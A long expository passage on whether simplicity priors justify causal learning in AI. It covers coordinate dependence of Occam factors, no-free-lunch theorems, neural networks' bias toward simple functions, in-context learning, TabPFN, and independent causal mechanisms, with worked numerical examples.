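Changing coordinates has the same effect in physics. Muhlstein compares the line y = Ax + b with the parabola y = x² + Ax + b. Both have two free parameters, and the line is slightly shorter to write. But if we record z = y − x² instead of y, the parabola becomes z = Ax + b and the line becomes z = −x² + Ax + b. Such a change can be natural. If we ignore air resistance, a thrown ball follows a parabola in coordinates fixed to the ground and a straight line in coordinates that fall freely alongside it.

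The Occam factor also depends on the choice of coordinates. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might treat all values of p as equally probable, but could just as reasonably treat all values of p², the chance of two heads in a row, as equally probable. With the second choice, 11 heads in 20 tosses favour the fair coin by 3.1 to 1 instead of 3.4 to 1, and 15 heads favour the unknown bias by 4.7 to 1 instead of 3.2 to 1. In these examples, the choice changes the strength of the evidence but not which hypothesis it favours.

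### No free lunch, and data that compress

If no language is privileged, the preference for short descriptions needs some other justification. The no-free-lunch theorems appear to show that we can't justify it without assuming something about the world.

A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for each combination of three yes-or-no inputs covers eight combinations. If a learner has seen the answers for five, the other three can be filled in eight ways. If all eight ways are equally probable, any set of guesses will get half of the three answers right on average, so a learner that prefers short rules does no better than one that prefers long rules. David Wolpert proved the general result in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states that every learner has an average accuracy of 50% on unseen examples,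 taken over all problems with two possible answers. Wolpert counts only unseen examples because a learner could otherwise score well by reproducing its training data, as he explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

Goldblum and colleagues reply that weighting all problems equally is a very strong assumption. Even after a million 1s in a row, it would require us to give 0 and 1 the same probability for the next digit. It also amounts to assuming that the data have no pattern, since almost all strings are incompressible. At most 1 in 512 can be shortened by 10 bits or more. They use this fact to prove their own version of the theorem, that no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing if the labels in a large dataset are random.

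Real data, by contrast, have structure that makes them compressible. The researchers used bzip2, a standard compression program, to compress a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB, counting the decompression software. When they shuffled the data first, it compressed only to 836.7 MB. LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, compressed to 8.36 GB unshuffled and 9.69 GB shuffled. The researchers conclude that the theorems should play no part in deciding how to build learning systems, because the problems people care about share a great deal of structure.

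This is good evidence against the uniform assumption, but it doesn't show that a preference for simplicity is justified without any assumption. People collected these datasets, often because they expected to learn something from them, and extending the result to new data is an induction from past cases. Compressibility is also a matter of degree, and the speech data compressed only about 14% further than their shuffled version. Even when a file compresses a great deal, its shortest description can be wrong about how the data were produced.

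A world that runs on computable rules might still produce few simple patterns. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) examines processes less powerful than a universal computer, in which some outputs have short descriptions but seldom occur. It concludes that the simpler hypothesis is still often more probable for these processes, but that exceptions are no longer rare, which somewhat weakens the case for Occam's razor.

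### Guarantees that do not assume a simple world

Suppose a predictor averages over many hypotheses, giving hypothesis i a weight of w(i). On any sequence of data, its total log loss is at most −log₂ w(i) bits higher than that of hypothesis i alone, because the average probability of the data is at least w(i) times the probability that hypothesis i gives them. Under a simplicity prior such as Solomonoff's, the predictor therefore loses at most about 300 bits more than a hypothesis that takes 300 bits to describe, however long the data become.

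Sterkenburg denies that this supports Occam's razor. The guarantee requires every hypothesis to start with some weight above zero, but shorter ones don't need more. A prior that favoured long hypotheses over short ones, as far as probabilities that add up to 1 allow, would also eventually converge on the truth. He also shows that the same set of priors can be defined as mixtures with any computable weights, without mentioning program length.

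Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument shows that no real system can have the full guarantee. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can construct a computable sequence in which each digit is one that the predictor gave a probability of at most 0.5. The predictor will never learn that sequence. Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that this undermines the usual reply about the choice of language. Defenders cannot claim both that different versions of Solomonoff's prior converge with more data and that computers can approximate them, because the approximations do not always converge.

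Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal for some choice of universal computer. He thinks it is more useful to ask which assumptions a particular learner makes and which kinds of data they suit.

His earlier work is more favourable to simplicity. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, gives a qualified justification from the theory of empirical risk minimisation, the method of choosing the hypothesis in a given class that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the class is limited enough, success in training is unlikely to be luck. Goldblum and colleagues use a related guarantee for individual hypotheses. For a hypothesis of L bits tested on n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

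true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 6 percentage points for a hypothesis of 100 bits and 19 for one of 1,000 bits. The guarantee does not require the true hypothesis to be short. But it holds for any language we fix before seeing the data, including one with a short word for "grue". It also requires new examples to come from the same source as the old ones. If grue were the true hypothesis, emeralds examined after 2030 would not meet this requirement.

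This kind of argument justifies trusting a simple hypothesis's training score, but that score may be poor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that Sterkenburg's argument does not assume that the truth is simple, but finds the argument's wider relevance to decision-making unclear.

Muhlstein argues that simplicity nevertheless seems to work so well because people inherit their concepts from evolution, culture and earlier science, which have already adapted to the world. Hypotheses that are short in those concepts therefore tend to predict well. On this view, a simplicity prior that measures length in English, mathematics and computer code includes a great deal of earlier learning. Its success would be evidence that those languages suit the subject, and it could do much worse in a field for which people have not yet found good concepts.

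## Whether neural networks prefer simple functions

Ordinary neural networks have no explicit simplicity prior. They often have more parameters than training examples, so a huge number of functions would fit the data perfectly. Most of these functions would be useless on new examples, but trained networks tend to end up with ones that do well. For such networks, premises 1 and 2 become the claims about implicit bias that ordinary training reaches each function about as often as its posterior probability implies, and that the prior in this posterior favours simple functions. Researchers have tested both claims, mostly on small networks.

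### From parameters to functions

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a parameter called a weight, adds up the results and one more parameter (here called the offset), and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. A network consists of layers of these neurons. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied the map from each setting of the parameters to the function the network computes in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Many settings produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others.

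A single neuron with two yes-or-no inputs shows how this happens. Let it answer yes if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0,

where an input is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and draw both weights and the offset b at random between −1 and 1. Two such inputs allow 16 functions, so each would have a probability of 3 in 48 if all were equally likely. In fact the neuron answers yes to everything with a probability of 13 in 48, and no to everything with the same probability. It computes "and" with a probability of only 1 in 48. For "and", the offset must be negative, each weight must be too small to outweigh it alone, and the two weights together must be large enough. Few settings meet all these conditions. No setting at all makes a single neuron compute "exactly one of the two".

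For whole networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

P(f) is the probability that random parameters give the function f, K(f) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are now constants that depend on the map but not on f. A probable function can have a short codeword, and if the map takes few bits to describe, the map and the codeword together make a short description of the function. Functions that turn up often must therefore be simple. But the bound does not show that any functions turn up more often than others, which has to be tested by experiment.

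### Networks with seven yes-or-no inputs

A Boolean function of seven yes-or-no inputs can be written as a list of 128 yes-or-no answers, one for each combination of inputs, so there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Valle Pérez and colleagues took a network with two layers of 40 neurons each between input and output, drew its parameters at random up to ten billion times, and counted the functions it produced. If all functions were equally probable, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice.

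Instead, the probability of the function in place r of the ranking followed a simple formula closely:

P(r) = 1 / (r × 128 ln 2).

This gives the most common function about 1.1% of all draws. Over the whole ranking, the formula implies probabilities that span about 39 orders of magnitude, although the researchers could only confirm the upper end from their sample. All the common functions had low complexity, measured by how well a standard method compresses the list of answers. The results were similar when complexity was measured by the length of the shortest logical expression for a function. They were also similar for a larger network with random parameters that labelled 1,000 small photographs, using a different measure of complexity.

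Even a very strong preference for simple functions may not outweigh the greater number of complex ones. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so functions of 100 bits outnumber those of 20 bits by about 2^80 to 1. If each function's probability halves with every extra bit, the two effects cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability falls more slowly, most draws will be complex functions.

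In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested whether this balance matters for learning. They used ten-layer networks with the S-shaped activation function tanh, because the size of the random initial weights then controls the strength of the preference for simple functions. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the two effects nearly cancelled. When it was 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but a random draw was far more likely to give a complex one.

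The researchers trained both versions on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training answers, and picking one of these at random does no better than guessing. On simple targets, the networks with small initial weights made far fewer errors than those with large ones. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly.

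This is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success, because the researchers changed the strength of the preference and saw the errors change. They found the same pattern with handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Larger initial weights led to more errors. When the researchers made the MNIST target more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the labels, larger weights were less of a disadvantage. But they could not make the preference much stronger than it is in standard networks, so the experiments do not show whether a stronger one would help.

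### Gradient descent as a sampler

These probabilities come from drawing parameters at random. To sample from the posterior this way, we would draw many settings of the parameters and keep only those that fit all the training data. Nobody trains large networks like this, because almost every draw would fail. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, starts from one random setting and changes it in small steps that reduce the loss, each calculated from a small random batch of the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that this method is about equally likely to reach any of the settings that fit all the training data.

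Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, checked this by training a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained it a million times on 10,000 images, each time from a new random starting point, and stopped each run once it made no training errors. They then recorded its answers for 100 test images, which have about 1.3 × 10^30 possible sets of answers. They also drew a million sets of answers from an approximation to the posterior.

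The same few tens of these sets made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and their probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The two samples shared 913 sets of answers, which accounted for 97.70% of the probability under gradient descent and 99.96% under the posterior. The average error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the posterior. The researchers found broadly similar agreement with other kinds of network, other variants of gradient descent, and data such as film reviews. They concluded that most of the preference is already present before training.

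The agreement has limits. A factor of ten is small compared with 30 orders of magnitude, but it is large enough to affect accuracy. Batch size and optimiser also produced measurable differences. The tasks had only two possible answers and the test sets had at most 100 examples, because otherwise the same set of answers would hardly ever recur. The posterior calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The paper cites Wenzel and colleagues, who used a different approximation for networks of finite width and found larger differences between Bayesian and trained networks.

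Theory supports the comparison between gradient descent and Bayesian inference only under certain conditions. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states that gradient descent would follow the equation of a known method for sampling from a posterior if the noise in its steps were constant and equally strong in all directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that gradient descent can perform approximate Bayesian inference with a suitable step size, batch size and scaling of the steps. Practitioners usually choose these settings to get good predictions, which may require different values.

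Even where premise 1 holds for an ordinary network, the posterior is over the functions that network can compute, and the prior is whatever the network's design gives. That prior need not resemble a prior over written theories.

### Changing the preference, and removing it

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, gave random parameters to networks of many designs and measured the complexity of the resulting functions in three ways, including how well they compress and how rapidly the output changes with the inputs. Networks with the ReLU activation, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0, produced simple functions at any depth and with weights of any size. With tanh or sine activations, the functions became much more complex as the depth or the weights increased. Complexity fell with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within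 a layer, and with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. It rose when signals were multiplied by one another, as they are in transformers, the design behind most language models. The number of neurons in a layer made no difference.

They also built a network with no preference between slow and rapid variation. With random parameters, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless. Neural networks therefore have no fixed preference for simplicity, but those without any such preference do not seem to learn much.

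Another experiment in *Neural Redshift* bears more directly on premise 2. The inputs were lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The network had to add the numbers, divide the sum by M, and answer yes if the remainder was no more than half of M. ReLU networks learned the task for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, they answered all the training examples correctly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after the researchers adjusted a constant that controls the networks' preferred complexity.

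The three versions are about equally simple by description length, because the same short program computes each of them with one number changed. They differ in how often the answer switches between yes and no as the sum grows. On this evidence, ReLU networks prefer functions that vary slowly with their inputs, but a short program can also compute a function that varies fast. Many natural regularities may be both slow to vary and short to describe, but premise 2 is about description length. The compression measure in the Boolean experiments is closer to description length, although it only detects repeated patterns in a list of answers.

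Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, investigated how strong a preference for simple functions works best on each of more than 20 datasets. They used a program that adjusted the shape of the activation function, trained new networks with it, and kept changes that improved accuracy on held-out data. For image classification, the resulting function was very close to GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU already in wide use, and accuracy hardly improved. When networks had to predict the class of the same images as a number on a scale, new activation functions clearly helped, and the networks computed more complex functions.

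On 16 tabular datasets, standard networks mostly did worse than decision trees, which split the data by a series of yes-or-no questions. Adjusted activation functions closed the gap, but the best level of complexity differed between datasets. On 22 arithmetic tasks, a single activation function adjusted to all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

Teney and colleagues still think that a preference for simplicity works well on average. They suggest that researchers arrived at ReLU and similar activation functions by trial and error, largely on image tasks, which would explain why these functions suit images so well. The preference can also do harm, for example by leading a network to learn a shortcut that is simpler than the intended function. Their networks were small and basic, so the results do not show how much a large language model would gain from a different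 preference. In *Neural Redshift*, however, an untrained GPT-2 already produced fairly repetitive text, and the amount of repetition changed with the activation function.

### Choosing a hypothesis from the prompt

A trained language model can also pick up a rule from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. This is called in-context learning, and a preference for simplicity might appear here too. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) connects in-context learning to description length through prequential coding, in which a sender encodes each item in a sequence with a model learned from the items before it. The receiver can learn the same model from the items that have already arrived, so the sender never transmits the model. If a rule takes many examples to learn, the early predictions are poor and the code gets longer.

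The length of this code equals the log loss summed over the sequence. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that training a network to predict each next item jointly minimises the errors and the complexity of the model it learns from the prompt. On this account, ordinary log loss penalises complexity without an explicit penalty term.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested which rule a transformer follows when a simple rule and a complex one both fit. They used Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the last symbol (order 1) or on a fixed number of recent symbols, such as the last three (order 3). Every chain of order 1 is also a chain of order 3 in which the two older symbols make no difference.

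The researchers trained a small transformer on sequences from new random Markov chains, half of order 1 and half of order 3, then tested it on chains it had not seen. On order-3 chains, its predictions matched how often each symbol had followed the last three symbols earlier in the prompt. On order-1 chains, they matched how often each symbol had followed just the last symbol, although an order-3 rule could also have described the data. The researchers report similar results for linear regression. They also gave GPT-4 examples that fit two rules, copying the first digit or taking the majority of three others, and it consistently copied the first digit.

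In the Markov experiment, the Occam factor from the previous section predicts the preference without a simplicity prior. Suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s contains each of the eight possible runs of three symbols eight times, followed by a 0 four times and by a 1 four times. The best-fitting chain of order 1 and the best-fitting chain of order 3 then give the data the same likelihood. But order 1 has two free parameters and order 3 has eight. If we average over the parameters, as with the coin, we get

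P(D | order 1) / P(D | order 3) = (630⁴ / 19,835,652,870)² ≈ 63.

The data favour order 1 by about 63 to 1. Deora and colleagues explain their results in the same way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a transformer can learn to weigh hypotheses roughly as Bayes' rule requires, which supports premise 1 for this narrow task. It is weaker evidence for premise 2, because the researchers chose the two kinds of chain and trained the network on millions of examples of both. GPT-4's training was not designed around the two rules in its test, but a rule such as copying may be more common in the text it learned from.

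### A prior or a useful routine

Meta-training means training a network on many small learning tasks so that it later learns new tasks from fewer examples. In 2023, McCoy and Griffiths used it to train networks on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. Simple languages appeared more often than complex ones during training. The networks then learned new languages from little data, and McCoy and Griffiths concluded that the networks had acquired a simplicity prior.

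Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, propose instead that the networks acquired reusable routines, such as a way of counting. They call these routines "neural mechanisms", a term unrelated to mechanisms in a causal model. They generated 5,000 languages whose grammars took from 0 to 100 bits to describe, and varied whether simple or complex languages came up more often. They also trained some networks on a single language. Most of the networks were LSTMs, an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and can learn to count. For comparison, they also used GRUs, which are similar but cannot learn to count.

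| Meta-training | Expected if it instils a simplicity prior | Expected if it instils routines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 languages, mostly simple or mostly complex | Simple languages help more | The mix matters little | No clear difference |
| One language that needs counting or memory | Poor learning of other languages | Good learning of other languages | At least as good as with 5,000 languages |
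| One language that needs neither | Poor learning of other languages | Little benefit | Little benefit |
| The same training with GRUs | Some benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

The results count against the simplicity prior as an explanation of what McCoy and Griffiths saw. They also show again that description length doesn't always match how easy a pattern is for a network. The sets *ab*, *abab*, *ababab* and *ab*, *aabb*, *aaabbb* have grammars of about the same length, but only the second set requires a network to keep count.

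Goodale and colleagues inferred from the behaviour of LSTMs and GRUs that the networks contain a counter, but did not look inside them for one. Their grammars stopped at 100 bits, so the "complex" mix was of medium complexity. They did not test transformers. Their findings are compatible with those of Deora and colleagues, because Goodale and colleagues measured how well networks learn, while Deora and colleagues measured which of two rules a network follows. But Goodale and colleagues' findings do mean that learning well from few examples is not enough to show that a network has a simplicity prior, even after training on mostly simple tasks.

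### A prior over simple causal models

If the designers can generate data from the prior they want, they need not rely on the network's own preferences. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, did this for tables in which a network has to predict one column, such as a diagnosis, from the others. They produced each artificial table in four steps:

1. Draw a random causal model, favouring those with few variables and parameters.
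2. Pick some of its variables as the known columns and another as the column to predict. The rest remain latent variables.
3. Draw new noise for each row and compute every variable from its direct causes and noise.
4. Divide the values in the column to predict into classes.

TabPFN's designers drew half of the tables from random neural networks instead of causal models. They then trained a transformer to predict the missing class in some rows of each table from other rows given in full. Training covered about 9.2 million tables and took 20 hours on eight graphics processors. The training objective was log loss, which is lowest on average when the predictions equal the full Bayesian average described in the first section. Each hypothesis is a way of producing tables, and its prior is how often the designers' program draws it. TabPFN therefore meets premises 1 and 2 by design, to the extent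 that training succeeds. Its hypotheses include causal models.

The network then made predictions for real tables without further training. On 18 datasets with at most 1,000 training rows, 100 numerical columns and 10 classes, it clearly outperformed boosted decision trees, a standard method for such data. In less than a second, it did about as well as the best automated systems did after searching for a good model for an hour. This is evidence that the prior suits such small tables. It does not show that simple causal models produced the real tables, since a prior can help with prediction if the data merely resemble the output of such models.

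TabPFN also outputs only class probabilities. Hollmann and colleagues skip any explicit causal graph and state that the network does not perform causal inference. For the same reason as Bengio in *AI Scientists*, they average over the possible causal models instead of choosing one. They describe their method as "rung 1.5" on a ladder by Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal modelling. The first rung is association and the second is intervention. Like the table of frequencies in the lawn example, such a network could estimate the probability of rain from wet grass but could not account for the neighbour's hose. Its output also would not include the fact that rain wets the grass.

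## Whether the shortest description is a causal one

Premise 3 of the Scientist AI argument is that the shortest descriptions of large and varied data consist of causal mechanisms. If it is false, a system that prefers simplicity could arrive at short descriptions of its data that reverse cause and effect or leave the causes out. The best-developed argument for the premise starts from the idea that the world's mechanisms are independent of one another.

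### Independent mechanisms

Suppose a workshop has two machines that cut rods, and each cuts half of them. Rods from the first machine average 98 mm and those from the second 102 mm. In both cases, the lengths form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The machine affects the length, so a description in the causal direction gives each machine's share of the rods and then the distribution of lengths for each machine. A description in the reverse direction starts with the distribution of all lengths, which has two peaks, and then gives the probability that a rod of length y came from the second machine:

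P(second machine | y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(y − 100))).

The two descriptions agree on the probability of every combination of machine and length, but the two parts of the reverse description have to match. The midpoint of this S-shaped curve, 100 mm, must lie exactly halfway between the peaks, and its steepness, 4, must equal the distance between the peaks divided by the variance. If we moved the midpoint to 101 mm and left the distribution of lengths unchanged, the lengths of the rods from each machine would no longer form a bell curve. This match follows from the causal description but would be a coincidence in the reverse one.

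Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, used a general version of this example. They postulate that a causal hypothesis is acceptable only if we get the shortest description of all the probabilities by describing each mechanism separately. If X causes Y, this means that

K(P(X, Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)),

up to a constant, where K is Kolmogorov complexity. In other words, knowing how often the cause occurs does not help us describe how it produces its effect. This is the principle of independent causal mechanisms.

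Under this postulate, the reverse direction can never be shorter. Its two parts determine P(X, Y), so they need at least as many bits as P(X, Y) does (*Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, 2023). Janzing and Schölkopf prove that they need at most about twice as many. The two directions can tie, especially for variables with only two values. A probability of such a variable may have endless digits, but Janzing and Schölkopf think it "quite artificial" to call it complex for that reason, and it takes only a few bits once rounded.

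Janzing and Schölkopf's algorithmic Markov condition applies to single objects, such as texts that people may have copied from one another. Under this condition, the shortest description of all the objects together is as long as the sum of the shortest descriptions of each one given its direct causes. They derive the condition from a model in which a program computes each object from its direct causes and independent noise. The condition alone does not give the direction of causation, because describing text A and then B given A takes as many bits, up to a constant, as describing B and then A given B. According to *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021), we can identify the direction only by adding the postulate of independent mechanisms.

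Janzing and Schölkopf treat this independence as a first principle, without trying to prove it. It is plausible for the rods, since giving one machine more of the work need not change how either machine cuts. It is less plausible where people adapt to their circumstances. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, note that assuming independent mechanisms amounts to assuming that no agents took part in producing the data. In the lawn example, a gardener who moved to a wetter climate might change the rule for running the sprinkler, so we could learn something about the sprinkler's mechanism from the frequency of rain. This matters for systems that learn from text, because people wrote nearly all of that text for their own purposes.

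The principle also affects the choice of prior. Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, show that if a prior treats a cause and its mechanism as independent, the posterior does too. Further data on the cause alone then leave the estimate of the mechanism unchanged. For example, a list of which machine cut each rod, without the lengths, would not improve our estimate of the lengths. In their simulations, a prior that linked the cause and mechanism slowed learning, so they recommend keeping the two separate. A simplicity prior does not fully separate them, because a model that uses one number in two places is shorter than one with two different numbers. Such a prior would therefore give extra weight to accidental matches between a cause and its mechanism until the data ruled them out.

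### One dataset and then another

The rods are a favourable case because a single dataset contains the telltale match. A simpler example has no such match. Let X and Y each be 0 or 1. X is 1 half the time, and Y copies X 80% of the time. We then collect a second dataset after something raises the probability that X = 1 to 0.9, while Y still copies X 80% of the time.

| Direction of the model | Number it needs | First dataset | Second dataset |
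|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | P(X = 1) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| X → Y | P(Y = 1) when X = 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| X → Y | P(Y = 1) when X = 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Y → X | P(Y = 1) | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Y → X | P(X = 1) when Y = 1 | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| Y → X | P(X = 1) when Y = 0 | 0.2 | 0.69 |

In the first dataset, both models need the same three numbers and fit equally well, so a simplicity prior does not favour either, however many examples we collect. In the second dataset, only one number changes in the causal model, while all three change in the reverse model.

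At 7 bits per number, describing either dataset alone takes 21 bits in both directions. Describing the two together takes 28 bits in the causal direction, plus a bit or two to state which number changed, and 42 bits in the reverse direction. For ten datasets that differed only in P(X = 1), the totals would be about 84 bits in the causal direction and 210 in the reverse, and a simplicity prior would overwhelmingly favour the causal model.

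We can describe the reverse model more briefly because its three numbers always change together. We could state P(X = 1) for each dataset, apply the fixed copying rule and calculate the three numbers with Bayes' rule. But this shorter description contains the causal model, so a system that found the description would also have found the mechanism.

Simplicity could favour one direction only because conditions differed between the datasets, and how they differ also matters. Suppose P(X = 1) stays at 0.5 in the second dataset, but Y now copies X only 60% of the time. The three numbers become 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 in both directions, so the models are still tied.

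Researchers had proposed testing causal direction by how quickly a model adapts to new conditions. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) shows that the causal model adapts many times faster when the intervention is on the cause, as in the table. The 60% example suggests we should not expect the same advantage for every change.

An experiment on Y would settle the question even under the first conditions. If we set Y to 1 ourselves, X will still be 1 half the time, whereas the reverse model predicts that it will be 1 80% of the time.

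### Six models of one lawn

Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same statistical independences between the variables. Data collected under unchanging conditions cannot distinguish such graphs without a further assumption, such as independent mechanisms. Janzing and Schölkopf call this a basic limitation of the usual methods for inferring causes, which often leave a large class of equivalent graphs to choose from.

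In the lawn example, the graph has an arrow between every pair of variables. Such a graph implies no independences at all, so we can put the three variables in any of six causal orders and fit the diary exactly. One of the wrong orders starts with the grass:

- The grass is wet with a probability of 0.65.
- If it is wet, it rained with a probability of 0.46. If it is dry, it did not rain.
- The sprinkler ran if the grass is wet and it did not rain.

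The correct model also has two probabilities other than 0 and 1 (0.30 for rain and 0.5 for the gardener's coin), one case in which something never happens, and one short logical rule, so the two models are almost the same length. But the wrong one implies that the neighbour's hose would raise the probability of rain to 0.46.

Records from a wetter season would help here too. If it rained on 60 nights in 100, only one number in the correct model would have to change, from 0.30 to 0.60, while two would have to change in the wrong model, from 0.65 to 0.80 and from 0.46 to 0.75.

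Sometimes observation under one set of conditions is enough to identify the causal graph. Suppose the gardener tossed the coin every night, whatever the weather. Rain and the sprinkler would then be independent across the whole diary, but if the grass was wet and it had not rained, the sprinkler must have run. If there are no hidden causes and the independence is not an accident, only the graph in which rain and the sprinkler both cause wet grass fits this pattern.

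At the other extreme, *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which no amount of passive data gives any information about the causal graph. A learner's chance of correctly giving the effects of every single intervention is at most 2^(−m²), where m sets the size of the model. For m = 5, that is about 1 in 34 million. For one randomly chosen intervention and outcome, the learner's estimate of the probability will be off by at least 0.25 on average. Since the family was built to be hard, this doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. But a larger network would not solve it. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) reports that even networks able to represent any function cannot, in general, recover the effects of interventions from observations alone.

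Latent variables add to the difficulty. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that learns models of chemical reactions, blood glucose and nerve cells. Murphy explains that passive data typically do not determine a model with latent variables or mechanisms, but that interventions can distinguish explanations that passive data cannot.

Some ambiguities cannot be resolved by any experiment. Bengio and colleagues give the example of two models, one in which mass in kilograms causes mass in pounds and one in which pounds cause kilograms. Nobody can change one quantity without changing the other, so no observation can favour either model. This ambiguity is harmless because the two models agree about everything that could happen. Murphy takes a similar view of latent variables. He judges a model by how well it predicts new experiments and does not require it to recover one true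 mechanism, since different latent models can make similar predictions about interventions. By this standard, the wrong model of the lawn fails, while both models of mass pass. But a model could also pass with latent variables quite unlike those a scientist would choose, which weakens the link between premises 3 and 4.

### Shortcuts that are shorter than the cause

So far, the causal model has been at least as short as its rivals. But a shortcut can be much shorter than the causal model, and a preference for simplicity may then favour the shortcut, as Teney and colleagues warned.

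In an invented example, a system predicts which bolts on a bridge will rust. A combination of salt, humidity and coating causes the rust, and the full rule takes 300 bits to state. Most of the bolts exposed to salt came from a coastal depot that puts blue tags on them. The rule "bolts with blue tags rust" takes 20 bits. In the records, the tag rule is right for 95% of the bolts and the full rule for 99%.

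| Number of bolts | Tag rule, bits for rule and data | Full rule, bits for rule and data |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 + 143 = 163 | 300 + 40 = 340 |
| 5,000 | 20 + 1,432 = 1,452 | 300 + 404 = 704 |

The tag rule gives the shorter total description for up to about 1,360 bolts. If it were also right 99% of the time, it would keep its 280-bit advantage however many bolts we recorded, but it would still fail as soon as the depot changed its tags.

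The Scientist AI proposal's main safeguard against false confidence is to average over hypotheses, but this would not help much here. With 500 bolts, the full rule has 2^(−177) times the weight of the tag rule, so it would barely affect the average. The safeguard works when two explanations have similar weight, and a simplicity prior can make the weights very unequal.

Premise 3, however, is about large and varied data, and variety reduces the shortcut's advantage in two ways. Records from a depot that tags its bolts at random would show that the shortcut fails. And if the system also learned about rust from ships and cars, its theory would already contain the long rule, so applying that rule to bolts might take only a few bits. The premise is therefore most plausible for causes that appear in many subjects, and least plausible for a cause that matters in one narrow dataset.

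A model trained to predict accurately may learn something other than the intended cause, even if it has no preference for short rules. Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, examined 2,695 configurations of neural networks trained to predict the motion of a system coupled to its surroundings. Each network compressed its observations with an encoder, and the best encoder for prediction tracked the surroundings instead of the system. Liu also presents a proof that, for some stable systems, every encoder with the lowest possible prediction error does this, so enlarging the network cannot fix the problem.

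In a further test, Liu used a nonlinear oscillator with a hidden, randomly varying environment. The networks mainly represented the environment in 55% of tasks. When Liu calculated the loss only from observations of the oscillator, that share fell to 24%.

The paper is a single author's preprint, and its proof shows that such systems exist but not that they are common. The result is also not quite a case of a shortcut, because the surroundings help produce the data. They are the wrong thing to track only because the researcher is interested in the oscillator. Prediction error does not include that interest unless someone builds it into the loss, as Liu did in the second version of the test.

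### What a system must know to stay accurate

If a shortcut fails when conditions change, perhaps a system that stays accurate through enough changes must have learned the causes. Richens and Everitt proved a theorem of this kind for a setting that includes prediction tasks, in which the system's decision does not affect the outcome.

The two variables from the table show how the proof works. A system has to guess Y without seeing X, but it knows which interventions may occur and their probabilities. We set X to 1 with probability q, and otherwise set Y to 0. Y then equals 1 with probability 0.8q, so the best guess switches from 0 to 1 when q passes 0.625. An observer who sees only the guesses can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to recover 0.8, the probability that Y is 1 when X is 1. If Y caused X, setting X would not affect Y. Y would then equal 1 with probability 0.5q, so guessing 1 would never be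 better than guessing 0.

Richens and Everitt prove the general case for almost all tasks in which the best decision depends on conditions. If a system chooses optimally under every mixture of a broad class of interventions, its decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its success. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, they determine an approximate model that may lack some weak links. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out good decisions for each intervention.

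The theorem applies widely because it makes no assumption about the system's architecture or training. But it does assume that the system does well under interventions on all the relevant variables, including those the system cannot observe. Low log loss on data like the training data does not show that a system meets this assumption. In our example, the reverse model would score perfectly on new data from the first conditions but fail once we set Y ourselves.

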